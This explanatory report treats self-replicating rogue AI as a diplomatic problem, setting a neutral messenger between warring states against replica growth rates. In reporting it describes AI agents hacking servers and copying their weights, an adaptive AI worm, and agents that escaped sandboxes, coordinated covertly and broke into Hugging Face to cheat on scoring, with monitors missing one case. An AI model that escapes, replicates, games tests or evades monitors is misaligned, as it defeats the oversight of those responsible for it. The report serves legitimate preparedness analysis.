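# Neutral Intermediaries and the Speed of a Self-Replicating Rogue AI

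## Two states at war, a spreading AI and a neutral messenger

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. If it can also copy itself between computers, it may spread to machines in many countries, and then no government can remove it alone. Some of the governments that would have to cooperate might be at war with each other, with their embassies closed and no direct line between their capitals. For about 150 years, states in that position have sent messages through a neutral third state. This arrangement developed around matters such as consular cases and prisoner swaps, which can usually wait a day. An AI that doubles its number of copies every few hours leaves less time than that, although one that doubles every few days may leave plenty.

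### How an AI copies itself

A language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots and agents, is essentially a very large file of numbers (its weights) plus the software that runs them. The model normally cannot read its own weights, but it doesn't need to read them to copy them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that an agent that can type commands on a computer with access to the file could copy it and start a new instance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term self-replication when an agent puts its weights, application code and supporting software on another machine without human supervision, and the resulting copy works. Each working copy is called a replica and can make further replicas.

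*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that combined these steps. The agent found a security flaw in a web application on a target server, used it to get a login and took full control of the machine. It then copied over the weights (about 119 gigabytes for the largest model tested), installed the program that runs them and checked that the new copy responded. In one run, a single prompt started a chain of replicas that spread from Canada through the United States and Finland to India in under three hours, with each replica attacking the next machine.

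The targets were easy to attack, though. Each had one deliberate flaw and no defences, and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt also told the agent which server to attack. On the open internet, an agent would have to find its own targets, and these would need powerful graphics processors to run models of this size, which few internet-facing servers have. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck.

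Other specialists doubt that the danger is close. Watkins, one of the security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, says that replicating a full model "is not like copying a small worm across a network" (a worm is a program that spreads by itself). The experts expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, considered small models on cheap household devices such as off-brand TV boxes. They think such replicators may be only months away and hard to shut down, but might spread slowly, taking days to double in number.

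*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in and breaking out, both of which AI agents have already done, from full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes one break-in, a multi-day intrusion by about 700 OpenAI agents into another organisation's systems.

### Why there is no single off switch

A company can stop a model that runs only in its own data centre by switching off the machines. This no longer works once the model has copied itself elsewhere. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, each replica carried its own weights and ran on its own hardware, so it didn't depend on the machine it came from. Someone has to disable every copy, because a cleanup that removes 1,023 of 1,024 replicas sets the growth back by only ten doublings.

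Containment here means stopping new replicas and removing the existing ones, for example by revoking stolen logins, blocking traffic or switching machines off. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, treats stopping and removal as separate steps. The distinction matters because an AI that works against its pursuers may leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and these can start up again once the emergency measures end. The same framework adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A replicator that the authorities catch on three machines falls well short of that definition, but the same program on thirty thousand machines might meet it, so time alone can turn an incident into a loss of control. Somani, Friedman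 and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, similarly caution that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

A government can order a hosting company on its own territory to shut down a rogue AI, but it cannot give that order abroad. Gruetzemacher sees two options once an AI is entrenched across the world: states coordinate, or one of them violates the sovereignty of others. The second option is a problem between enemies, because if one side's hackers enter the other side's servers to delete replicas, the servers' owners will see an enemy intrusion.

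### What a neutral messenger does

An intermediary is a third state or body that carries messages between two governments that will not or cannot talk directly. A protecting power is a more formal intermediary, a state with a mandate to represent one country's interests in another. Switzerland is the best-known example. According to the Swiss foreign ministry's page *Good offices* (FDFA, 2026), a protecting power takes over some consular or diplomatic tasks when two states break off relations, which can include passing messages between them. Switzerland held eight such mandates in February 2026. It has represented the United States in Iran since 1980, while Pakistan represents Iran in Washington, so two enemies may well have different messengers, one for each direction.

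Switzerland can offer itself as a protecting power or wait for a request, but either way all parties must consent, according to the FDFA's *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980*. Formalizing a mandate can be slow. Mexico broke off relations with Ecuador on 5 April 2024, and the FDFA's *Switzerland takes on protecting power mandate for Mexico and Ecuador* dates the two agreements to 15 and 24 June, more than ten weeks later. Nobody was in a hurry, and two governments facing a common emergency could presumably improvise something faster. Still, it is very valuable to have a mandate in place before the emergency begins.

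A messenger only has to deliver a message, which is a much smaller job than mediating. A mediator helps the parties work out a settlement, and this takes as long as they need to agree. In Mozambique, the government and the opposition asked for Swiss help in 2016 and signed a peace agreement in August 2019. In Swissinfo's *Need a diplomatic messenger?*, Philippe Welti, a former Swiss ambassador to Iran, named three conditions for carrying messages well: the channel must work at all hours, it must be completely confidential, and the messenger must be loyal to the text. "Nothing of me should be in the message," he said. The last condition is stricter for technical content than for diplomacy, because a paraphrase can preserve the sense of a threat or an offer, but a network address with one wrong digit points to a different machine.

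Welti (2026), in *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran*, argues that someone must be able to speak to both sides even during active fighting, and that such channels have repeatedly prevented escalation. He was making the case for a Swiss role between Washington and Tehran, so his claim should be discounted somewhat. But Snopes' *Here's How Countries in Conflict, Like Iran and the US, Still Talk* (2020) cites the Swiss foreign ministry's confirmation that a Swiss diplomat delivered an American message in Tehran, and heard Iran's position, on the day of the reports that the United States had killed the Iranian commander Qassem Soleimani. Two states can exchange messages about an AI in this way while they are still fighting, without a peace process.

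### What one enemy could need from the other

The first thing to pass on is a warning that an AI is loose, is copying itself and may already be on the other state's machines. Only one government may know this. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when an AI incident should go to the international level. Under these rules, the escape of a model's weights is enough by itself, even before anyone has been harmed. Part of the paper's argument is that no single actor in such cases can see both the source of the risk and the damage. That closely fits two states at war when one has the developer's records and the other has the infected servers.

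The two states also need to assure each other that they are not attacking. A government that discovers a replicating AI at home might cut network links, shut down data centres and put its cyber units on alert, and the enemy could mistake this for preparation for an attack. It could also mistake the AI's own activity for an attack already under way. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at the research organisation RAND in which about fifty participants, some of them current or former senior US officials, advised the president during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. The participants regarded the attack as an act of war if China was responsible, and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI was responsible they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw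 that they could hardly do both. These were Americans in a two-hour role-play that began with no war under way, and two countries already fighting each other would presumably be even more inclined to assume hostile intent.

A state that mistakes a spreading AI for an enemy attack may be hard to convince otherwise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a remark by Meserole, from a 2023 conversation about AI in nuclear command, that an accident with a military AI would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate if the other side took it for aggression. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes secure channels between senior American and Chinese AI and cybersecurity officials, partly so that neither side mistakes a sudden AI development for the start of an attack.

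The other side also needs technical signs for finding the replicas. Air and colleagues list some general ones, namely large file transfers, unusual load on graphics processors, newly started model-running software and network scanning. They explain that these signs are weak because their agents moved the weights by several methods and set up each copy differently, and because large transfers are routine for anyone who works with AI. The developer of the escaped system could offer more specific signs, such as a digital fingerprint of the weights file, the accounts the AI has used or the text of its instructions (in the four-machine chain, every replica passed the original prompt to the next). A list of infected addresses goes out of date as fast as the AI spreads, but a fingerprint works until a replica alters the file.

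A fourth need is for the other government to act on machines that only it can lawfully reach. The last is its consent to joint steps, such as cutting a shared network link at an agreed minute or leaving each other's repair crews and responders alone for two days.

Getting consent through a messenger takes longer than delivering a warning. The right person only has to read a warning, but consent requires a reply, so it takes two trips through the neutral state plus the time the other government needs to decide.

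| What has to pass | Does the sender need an answer? | Fewest trips through the neutral state |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | No | 1 |
| Assurance that defensive steps are not an attack | No, though the reader may ask for proof | 1 |
| Technical signs of replicas | No | 1 |
| Request to act on the other side's machines | Not for the action, only to learn whether it happened | 1, or 2 with confirmation |
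| Consent to joint steps | Yes | 2 |

The one-trip entries depend on the receiving government believing the warning. The neutral state vouches only that it delivered the text faithfully, not that the text is true, and an enemy has every reason to suspect a trick. If the receiving government asks for evidence, the exchange takes more than one trip. Sending the technical signs of the AI with the warning could avoid much of this problem, because the government could then search its own servers and, if it found a replica, would not have to take anyone's word for it. Some suspicion would remain, because an enemy could also send a list of machines to switch off as an act of sabotage.

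### An invented case

The following scenario is invented. States A and B are at war. They have withdrawn their diplomats and have no standing direct line between their governments. State C is neutral, has working embassies in both capitals and already acts as each side's protecting power in the other.

A company in A is testing an AI agent. The agent copies itself to a rented server that belongs to someone else, and the copy starts running. That moment is hour zero. The AI is not a weapon and nobody in A sent it anywhere, but B has no means of knowing this. From the rented server further replicas spread to machines in A, in B and in several third countries. A finds out first, because the company has the logs. (In reality B or one of the third countries could just as well notice first, and the message would then have to travel the other way.)

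Four delays lie between hour zero and the first useful step in B:

1. **Noticing.** Someone in A has to realise that a replica is running outside the company's machines.
2. **Deciding to tell.** The news has to climb from the company to A's leaders, who must then choose to inform an enemy.
3. **Relaying.** The message goes from A through C to B. This is the relay time, which runs from A's decision to send until someone in B who is able to act has read the message.
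4. **Acting.** B has to check the message, give orders and get machines disconnected.

The delays follow one another, so they add up. If the total delay is *D* and the doubling time is *T*, a single replica at hour zero becomes about 2^(*D*/*T*) replicas by the time B moves, as long as the AI keeps finding suitable machines. If *D* is 48 hours, for illustration, a doubling time of 6 hours gives 2^8, or 256, replicas, while a doubling time of four days gives 2^0.5, or about 1.4, so one or two replicas. Making the relay six hours faster halves the number in the first case and barely changes it in the second.

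Diplomacy is not necessarily slower than the AI's spread. Before every doubling, the software has to break into a well-equipped server and move a hundred gigabytes onto it, which may take a long time. A diplomat who has a short text and ready access to the foreign ministry may be able to deliver a message quickly. The relay is also only one of the four delays. If the company in A takes two weeks to notice, it hardly matters whether C relays the message in two hours or twenty.

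## Estimating how fast a self-replicating AI spreads

The doubling time determines how much the AI spreads during each hour of delay, and nobody has measured it outside a laboratory. The experiments published in 2026 suggest a range from about an hour to several days. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the experimenters supplied in advance, such as the address of the next target or a machine with the right processor.

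### What the experiments measured

In the four-machine chain that Air and colleagues ran across three continents, three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or just under 54 minutes each. Across their experiments, one copy took 30 to 60 minutes. The chain was a single run with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, and the researchers stopped it after the third copy. It grew by only one machine at a time because each replica attacked one target and then handed over to its successor. For the number of replicas to double every hour, all of them would have to keep attacking new machines, which the researchers didn't test here.

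Most attempts failed, but success rates varied widely by model. On the first target, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working replica in 16 of 48 attempts (33%), while Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 29 of 36 (81%). Both figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The 81% is not a growth rate, because Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights and installed another model, Qwen3.5-122B, so the next generation would have had that model's abilities. Qwen3.5-122B itself succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target. Its replicas then succeeded in 9% of attempts on a second target and 6% on a third. The targets had different flaws, so the decline doesn't prove that copies get worse. The replicas took full control of the target in more than 90% of attempts, and most of their failures came later, while setting up the new copy.

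Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Windows servers and household devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. By the end, the worm had installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. It took about five days to reach half. Going from one machine to about 21 in 168 hours is roughly 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours.

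The 38-hour doubling time is only an average. The number of infected machines rose by about three a day at first and then more slowly, rather than doubling at regular intervals. The design of the experiment probably explains this. Most of the machines had no graphics processor, so the copies on them relied for their reasoning on a shared pool of processors outside the network, which could handle about ten requests at a time for each run. More copies therefore extended the worm's reach without increasing its capacity to reason. Exponential growth requires the number of processors to grow along with the number of copies.

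Guan and colleagues separately tested the harder task of copying the model itself, on machines with their own processors. Starting with administrator access, the agent installed the model and launched a working replica in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). A light copy that relied on a model running elsewhere worked in 30 of 32. The propagation times may therefore be too short for a worm that starts with one processor and has to capture the rest.

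The newest results come from Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic, who estimated a doubling time of days on cheap household devices. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the model GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials. But the devices had a maintenance port that required no password, and the researchers regard the result as an upper bound. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the tests left out some security steps. GLM-5.2 was also spreading a smaller model rather than itself, the same problem as with Opus 4.6.

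In another test, the two researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If an agent had to write an illustrative 100,000 tokens to take over the next set of boxes, the writing alone would take almost three days.

### Why a model is slow to move

Older computer worms spread faster. SQL Slammer's infections doubled about every 8.5 seconds at the start of its outbreak in January 2003. Code Red's doubled about every 37 minutes in 2001, fairly close to the 54 minutes per copy in the laboratory chain. Slammer was a few hundred bytes and fit into one network packet. It used one known flaw and sent itself to random addresses without first examining the machines.

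An AI with 119 gigabytes of weights has to move about 300 million times as much data as a 400-byte worm. Copying the weights takes 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours over one a tenth as fast. The AI also has to work out how to break into each target. Guan and colleagues attribute their worm's slow pace to the hundreds of model calls that each target required.

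The speed of spread also depends on where a copy can run. Slammer could use almost any machine that had the flaw, whereas a large model also needs a suitable graphics processor. Guan and colleagues estimate from NVIDIA's sales that 15 to 20 million data-centre processors shipped over four years, most of them large enough for the model in their worm. This figure doesn't measure how many of them an intruder could reach from the internet.

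An AI worm spreads more slowly than a conventional worm but is harder to stop with a software update. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks and stops spreading once owners have repaired the flaws it exploits. The Toronto worm devised different attacks for different machines. Three of its targets had flaws that became public only after the worm's model was trained, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them.

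Several things could make such an AI spread faster. One is the use of smaller models that are just as capable. Qwen3.6-27B has less than a quarter of the parameters of Qwen3.5-122B and ran on one processor instead of two, but it succeeded more often on the first target. Faster processors would shorten the reasoning, which is why Guan and colleagues expect defenders to have less time. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agent fetched the weights from a public download site instead of the infected machine, so a slow upload need not delay a replica, though the site's operator could notice the downloads or block them.

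A rogue AI that hijacked household devices would have enough machines but would still be short of computing power. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news article about the Anthropic study, reports the researchers' estimate for two million hijacked devices, roughly the peak size of a real network called Kimwolf. At 15 devices per copy, they could run about 133,000 copies of the model, which together would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips, a common data-centre processor. A count of replicas can therefore greatly overstate a rogue AI's power.

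### When a population of replicas grows

Copying is only half of the matter, because replicas also disappear when owners clean their machines, passwords expire or someone pulls a plug. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt an equation from ecology that sets the gains against the losses. If each replica works alone, it reads:

*τ* × d*N*/d*t* = *N* × (*κq* − *μ*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
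|---|---|
| *N* | Number of active replicas |
| d*N*/d*t* | Rate at which that number changes |
| *τ* (tau) | Average length of one attempt to add replicas |
| *q* | Probability that an attempt by a single replica succeeds |
| *κ* (kappa) | Average number of replicas that a successful attempt adds |
| *μ* (mu) | Share of existing replicas lost during one attempt |

The solution is exponential, so after a time *t* the number of replicas has multiplied by e^((*κq* − *μ*)*t*/*τ*). The population grows if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ*. Suppose a tenth of the replicas disappear during each attempt. More than one attempt in ten then has to succeed if each success adds one replica, but more than one in fifty is enough if each success opens up a cluster with room for five.

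This condition does not depend on the size of the population. A hundred replicas working independently make a hundred times as many copies as one replica and have a hundred times as many losses, so either both populations grow or both shrink.

Collaboration changes this. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through many possible sequences of steps, most of which fail. A group can divide the search and share what it finds. Searching one step deeper multiplies the work, and each extra step of depth solves a fixed fraction of the cases that were still failing. If the useful work grows in proportion to the number of replicas, the probability of success becomes:

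*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*ref) × (*N*/*N*ref)^(−*β*)

Here *p*ref is the success rate measured in a test group of *N*ref replicas, and *β* (beta) says how much the group gains from size. Each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−*β*). The growth equation stays the same except that *p*(*N*) replaces *q*. Now size matters, because a small group may succeed too rarely to make up for its losses while a large group of the same replicas succeeds often enough. The population at which gains equal losses is:

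*N*crit = *N*ref × [(1 − *p*ref)/(1 − *μ*/*κ*)]^(1/*β*)

In the paper's worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents together and finds a success rate of 10%, but growth requires 20%. With *β* at 0.035, each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, yet the success rate still reaches 20% at about 463 agents. A population shrinks below that threshold and grows above it, even though the individual agents are no more capable. The threshold is extremely sensitive to *β*. Doubling *β* to 0.07 lowers it to about 86 agents, and reducing *β* to 0.01 raises it to about two million.

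Nobody knows the real value. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. According to them, OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks only cover teams of up to 16. The model also assumes that all replicas join in one shared attempt and that a success adds replicas in proportion to the size of the whole group. These assumptions seem generous for copies scattered across other people's networks, because the copies would first have to find each other and defenders might notice their messages. However, the agents in the OpenAI incident of July 2026 did share their discoveries on a message board they had made.

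If there is a threshold, partial containment helps more than simple doubling suggests. A cleanup that leaves one replica out of 1,024 would then probably eliminate the AI, because a single replica would be far below the threshold. If the threshold is 463 and 700 replicas are running, half in A and half in B, A can clean up its own half and the remaining 350 will tend to die out even if B does nothing. With 2,000 replicas, A's cleanup would leave 1,000, so A needs B's help and the message to B becomes necessary rather than just useful.

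### What a delay of twelve hours costs

The cost of delay is easiest to see without collaboration and in steps. Suppose that every replica makes one attempt after another, that each attempt lasts just under 54 minutes, and that a success adds one replica. After each round the number of replicas has multiplied by

1 + success rate − loss rate.

Twelve hours hold about 13.4 such rounds. If every attempt succeeds and nobody removes anything, the number doubles each round, and 2^13.4 is about 10,800. At a success rate of 33% the number grows by a third each round, and 1.33^13.4 is about 46. (The smooth equation gives about 84 for the same inputs, because it lets attempts finish at any moment instead of all together at the end of a round.)

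For the Toronto worm, using the average doubling time directly makes more sense and gives 2^(12/38), or about 1.2. The table also includes the 9% that Air and colleagues measured on their second target and a doubling time of four days, one possible reading of "days" in Zhou and Freeman's estimate.

| Assumed pace, with no losses | Doubling time | Growth in 12 hours | Growth in 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
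| Every 54-minute attempt succeeds | 54 minutes | × 10,800 | More than there are machines |
| 33% of attempts succeed | 2.2 hours | × 46 | × 4.4 million |
| 9% of attempts succeed | 7.2 hours | × 3.2 | × 100 |
| Average of the Toronto worm | 38 hours | × 1.2 | × 2.4 |
| Doubling every four days | 96 hours | × 1.1 | × 1.4 |

If a diplomat held the message overnight, little would change in the bottom two rows, but in the second row there would be dozens of times as many machines to clean. These figures are averages, and the growth of a population that starts from a single replica depends a lot on luck. If a replica has a 33% chance of copying itself in each round and a 5% chance of being removed, its line dies out early in roughly 15% of cases.

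### How a warning slows the growth

A warning initially raises the loss rate, because people who know what to look for find more replicas, but it doesn't change the AI's success rate. At a success rate of 33%, the number of replicas grows about 27-fold in twelve hours if defenders remove 5% per round, and about 5-fold if they remove 20%. Growth stops if they remove 33% per round. If they remove 40%, the population shrinks to less than two fifths of its starting size in twelve hours.

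Growth stops once defenders remove the average replica before it has made one copy of itself. At a success rate of 33%, they have about 2.7 hours to find and remove the average replica, which is very little time to search thousands of strangers' machines. At the Toronto worm's average pace they would have about 55 hours, and with a doubling time of four days, almost six days. Ordinary system administrators could plausibly meet the last two deadlines if someone gave them good technical signs to search for.

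Each government can raise the loss rate only on its own territory, however, so it matters whether A warns its enemy B. Suppose that A and B each have two fifths of the suitable machines, that third countries have the rest, and that new replicas land in those proportions. Suppose also that a government that knows about the AI removes half of the replicas on its soil in every round, which is optimistic. At a success rate of 33%, the replicas then multiply by about 46 in twelve hours if nobody acts, by about 18 if only A acts, and by about 4 if A and B both act. Warning B therefore slows the growth a great deal in this example, but doesn't stop it, because the machines in third countries keep producing new replicas. A would have to warn those countries too, and it can presumably telephone most of them directly.

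### Running out of machines

A population of replicas can't keep doubling forever, because as suitable machines become scarce, more and more attempts hit machines that already have a replica or can't run one. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that their basic model leaves this out. The Toronto worm slowed down in this way on a small scale, when the machines left among its 33 were mainly the difficult ones.

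*AgentWorm* (2026) gives a formula for the level at which such growth settles. The paper studies a different kind of spread, in which AI agents infect each other with hostile instructions and no weights are transferred, but the same arithmetic applies. The infected share levels off at one minus the ratio of the removal rate to the spreading rate. When defenders cleaned 5% of infected agents in each cycle of a simulation with 40,000 agents, about 95% ended up infected even with the most resistant model. If defenders clean half of the infected agents in each cycle, the formula gives about 37%. The infection disappears only when the removal rate exceeds the spreading rate.

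When an AI spreads by copying its weights, the maximum number of replicas depends mostly on how many machines have a suitable processor, an exploitable security flaw and an internet connection. No good count of these machines exists. If they held one in a thousand of the 15 to 20 million processors, they could run 15,000 to 20,000 replicas, assuming one processor each. At a success rate of 33%, a single replica could reach that limit in about 30 hours, or a little longer because the last targets are hard to find. The number of replicas could then never reach the 4.4 million in the table.

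Once a fast AI has filled the available machines, another day's delay in relaying a message adds hardly any replicas, although it gives the existing ones more time to hide or do harm. At the Toronto worm's average pace, filling the same machines would take about three weeks, so a message that arrived several days late could still prevent most of the growth.

### How far to trust laboratory speeds

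Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, finds the threat less novel than it seems, and there are good reasons to expect AI to spread more slowly in the real world than in the experiments. All of these tests gave the AI easier targets than real ones. Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one usable flaw, none had security software running, and all could reach each other directly. The agents of Air and colleagues didn't have to search for a target either. If only one machine in a hundred on the open internet is a suitable target, an agent has to find and reject about ninety-nine others for each one it can use, before its 54 minutes begin. The experimenters also told their agents to spread. Air and colleagues mention that the British government's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to 2025.

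Spread also depends on whether copies go on to make further copies. When Air and colleagues left the agent to launch the next attack itself, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working replica in only 2 of 32 attempts. At that rate, the number of replicas would take more than ten hours to double, even with easy targets and no losses.

However, the models are improving quickly. In 2025 the same institute, AISI, tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, although they could already do many of the separate tasks. They failed at tasks such as passing identity checks and keeping a copy running reliably. A year later, several models could complete the whole sequence on easy targets. Air and colleagues ran the same test on successive versions of Claude. Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%. Opus 4 had already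 taken full control of the target in every attempt, so the improvement over those nine months was in moving the files and getting the copy to run.

Some of the remaining failures also look fixable. Air and colleagues attribute many of theirs to transfers timing out or agents running out of working memory, and they did not try to tune the models for the task. The Toronto group deliberately left out improvements that would have made its worm harder to detect. 量子位 reports that in the Anthropic study, notes left by one generation for the next raised the success rate at setting up the model from 45% to as much as 84%. Replicas could therefore get better at copying as they spread. Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if such models keep improving at their past rate.

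The two arguments are mostly about different parts of the problem. Success on an easy target is rising quickly, but going from 81% to 100% would cut the doubling time only from about 63 minutes to 54. The experiments provide the least evidence about finding suitable machines and getting past the people who defend them. Better models will help with the search, but they can't increase the number of processors available. For an AI that has to find its own machines, a doubling time of one to several days therefore seems more likely at the end of 2026. A few hours is possible, at least for a while, if the AI gets into a large cluster or a group of similar servers with the same flaw. That case is worth planning for even if it is unlikely, because it is when the relay time matters most.

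In the invented case, A can estimate the doubling time without relying on laboratory results. If its investigators find traces showing that 3 replicas had started by 10 a.m. and 12 by 4 p.m., the number doubled twice in six hours, so the doubling time is about three hours. The counts must be based on when each replica started, not when it was discovered, or an improving search will look like faster spread. A will also miss most of the replicas in B, and with such small numbers the estimate could easily be wrong by half. But B could use even a rough figure to judge whether it has hours or days to act, and A can give that figure in one line of the message.

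## The time lost before anyone sends a warning

In the invented case, C's diplomats can do nothing until A gives them a message. Someone in A must first notice the escape, work out that an AI is responsible and whose AI it is, and decide to tell an enemy. The best evidence on how long such steps take comes from July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published detailed accounts.

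### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI intended to keep off the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant them to work separately, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. To cheat, they searched Hugging Face's systems, mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

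The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since internet access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet | 0 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts off their access | 3–5 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin | 8 |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | 9 |
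| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert, and staff begin to stop the test | 11 |
| 20 July | The companies discover that they are investigating the same incident | 12 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role | 13 |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a last remaining version from the same family of models | 21 |

No report describes the agents copying their own weights, so the incident had no replicas and, strictly speaking, no hour zero. The nearest equivalent is 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI's alert came 276 hours later. In that time, one replica would become about seven if the number doubled every four days, or about 150 at the Toronto worm's average pace.

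### Noticing that something is wrong

OpenAI had several warning signs before 8 July. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

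On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal software server, responders discovered that an intruder had gained administrator rights on it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' logins and started a rebuilt version. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The agents regained access to the internet a few minutes after midnight on 8 July.

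The delay therefore happened because different people saw different signs and nobody put them together, not because there were no alarms. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen the board weeks earlier. The June alert may also have been easy to dismiss because a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking. In the invented case, the company in A could likewise have evidence of an escape for weeks without the right people seeing it.

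Hugging Face noticed sooner. The agents first ran a command on its servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, about 46 hours later. By then the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's forensic report. Several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had combined them in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend had probably delayed the response. The attack may also have been fading already, because METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for unknown reasons.

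Other intrusions went unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests because of a configuration mistake, and broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case dates from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July, so at least one went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed and it found only in August.

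These months probably overstate how long a self-replicating AI could stay hidden. Each of Anthropic's cases involved a single agent working alone, for about 10 to 34 hours per run, and then the activity ended. A growing population of replicas gives defenders more chances to notice something. Suppose that somebody always notices once there are about 100 replicas. Starting from one replica, that takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings:

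| Doubling time | Time until there are 100 replicas |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 40 hours |
| 38 hours | 10.5 days |
| 4 days | 27 days |

Under this assumption, a slow AI stays hidden longer than a fast one but is no more widespread when somebody finds it. But if A then takes another 72 hours to identify the AI and decide to warn B, the number of replicas grows about 4,000-fold with a doubling time of six hours (if there are enough machines), and only 1.7-fold with a doubling time of four days.

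Better monitoring could shorten the wait. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and developers can use another AI to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and about nine days before the real alert. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind in July but didn't run them on these tests.

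The estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI made it with hindsight and about its own product. Anthropic found that its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. But a separate set of new monitors, which review the written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the model was in a simulation. Monitoring for self-replication also has a more basic limit, which is that the developer can read an agent's reasoning only on machines the developer controls. Once a replica is running on a stranger's server, someone has to notice it from the server's behaviour or from traces the original agent left.

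### Establishing that it is an AI, and whose

Hugging Face knew it was dealing with AI agents, but on 16 July it still didn't know which model they used or who was running them. Its staff contained the intrusion anyway by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen logins. B could clean its own servers the same way without knowing where the AI came from, but that would do nothing about the source. After the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

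Hugging Face's investigators also could not use leading commercial models to analyze the attack records, because the models' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They instead ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines. Hugging Face estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Investigators in B could have a harder time if companies in A own the best commercial models, so they would need a capable model of their own ready before the emergency.

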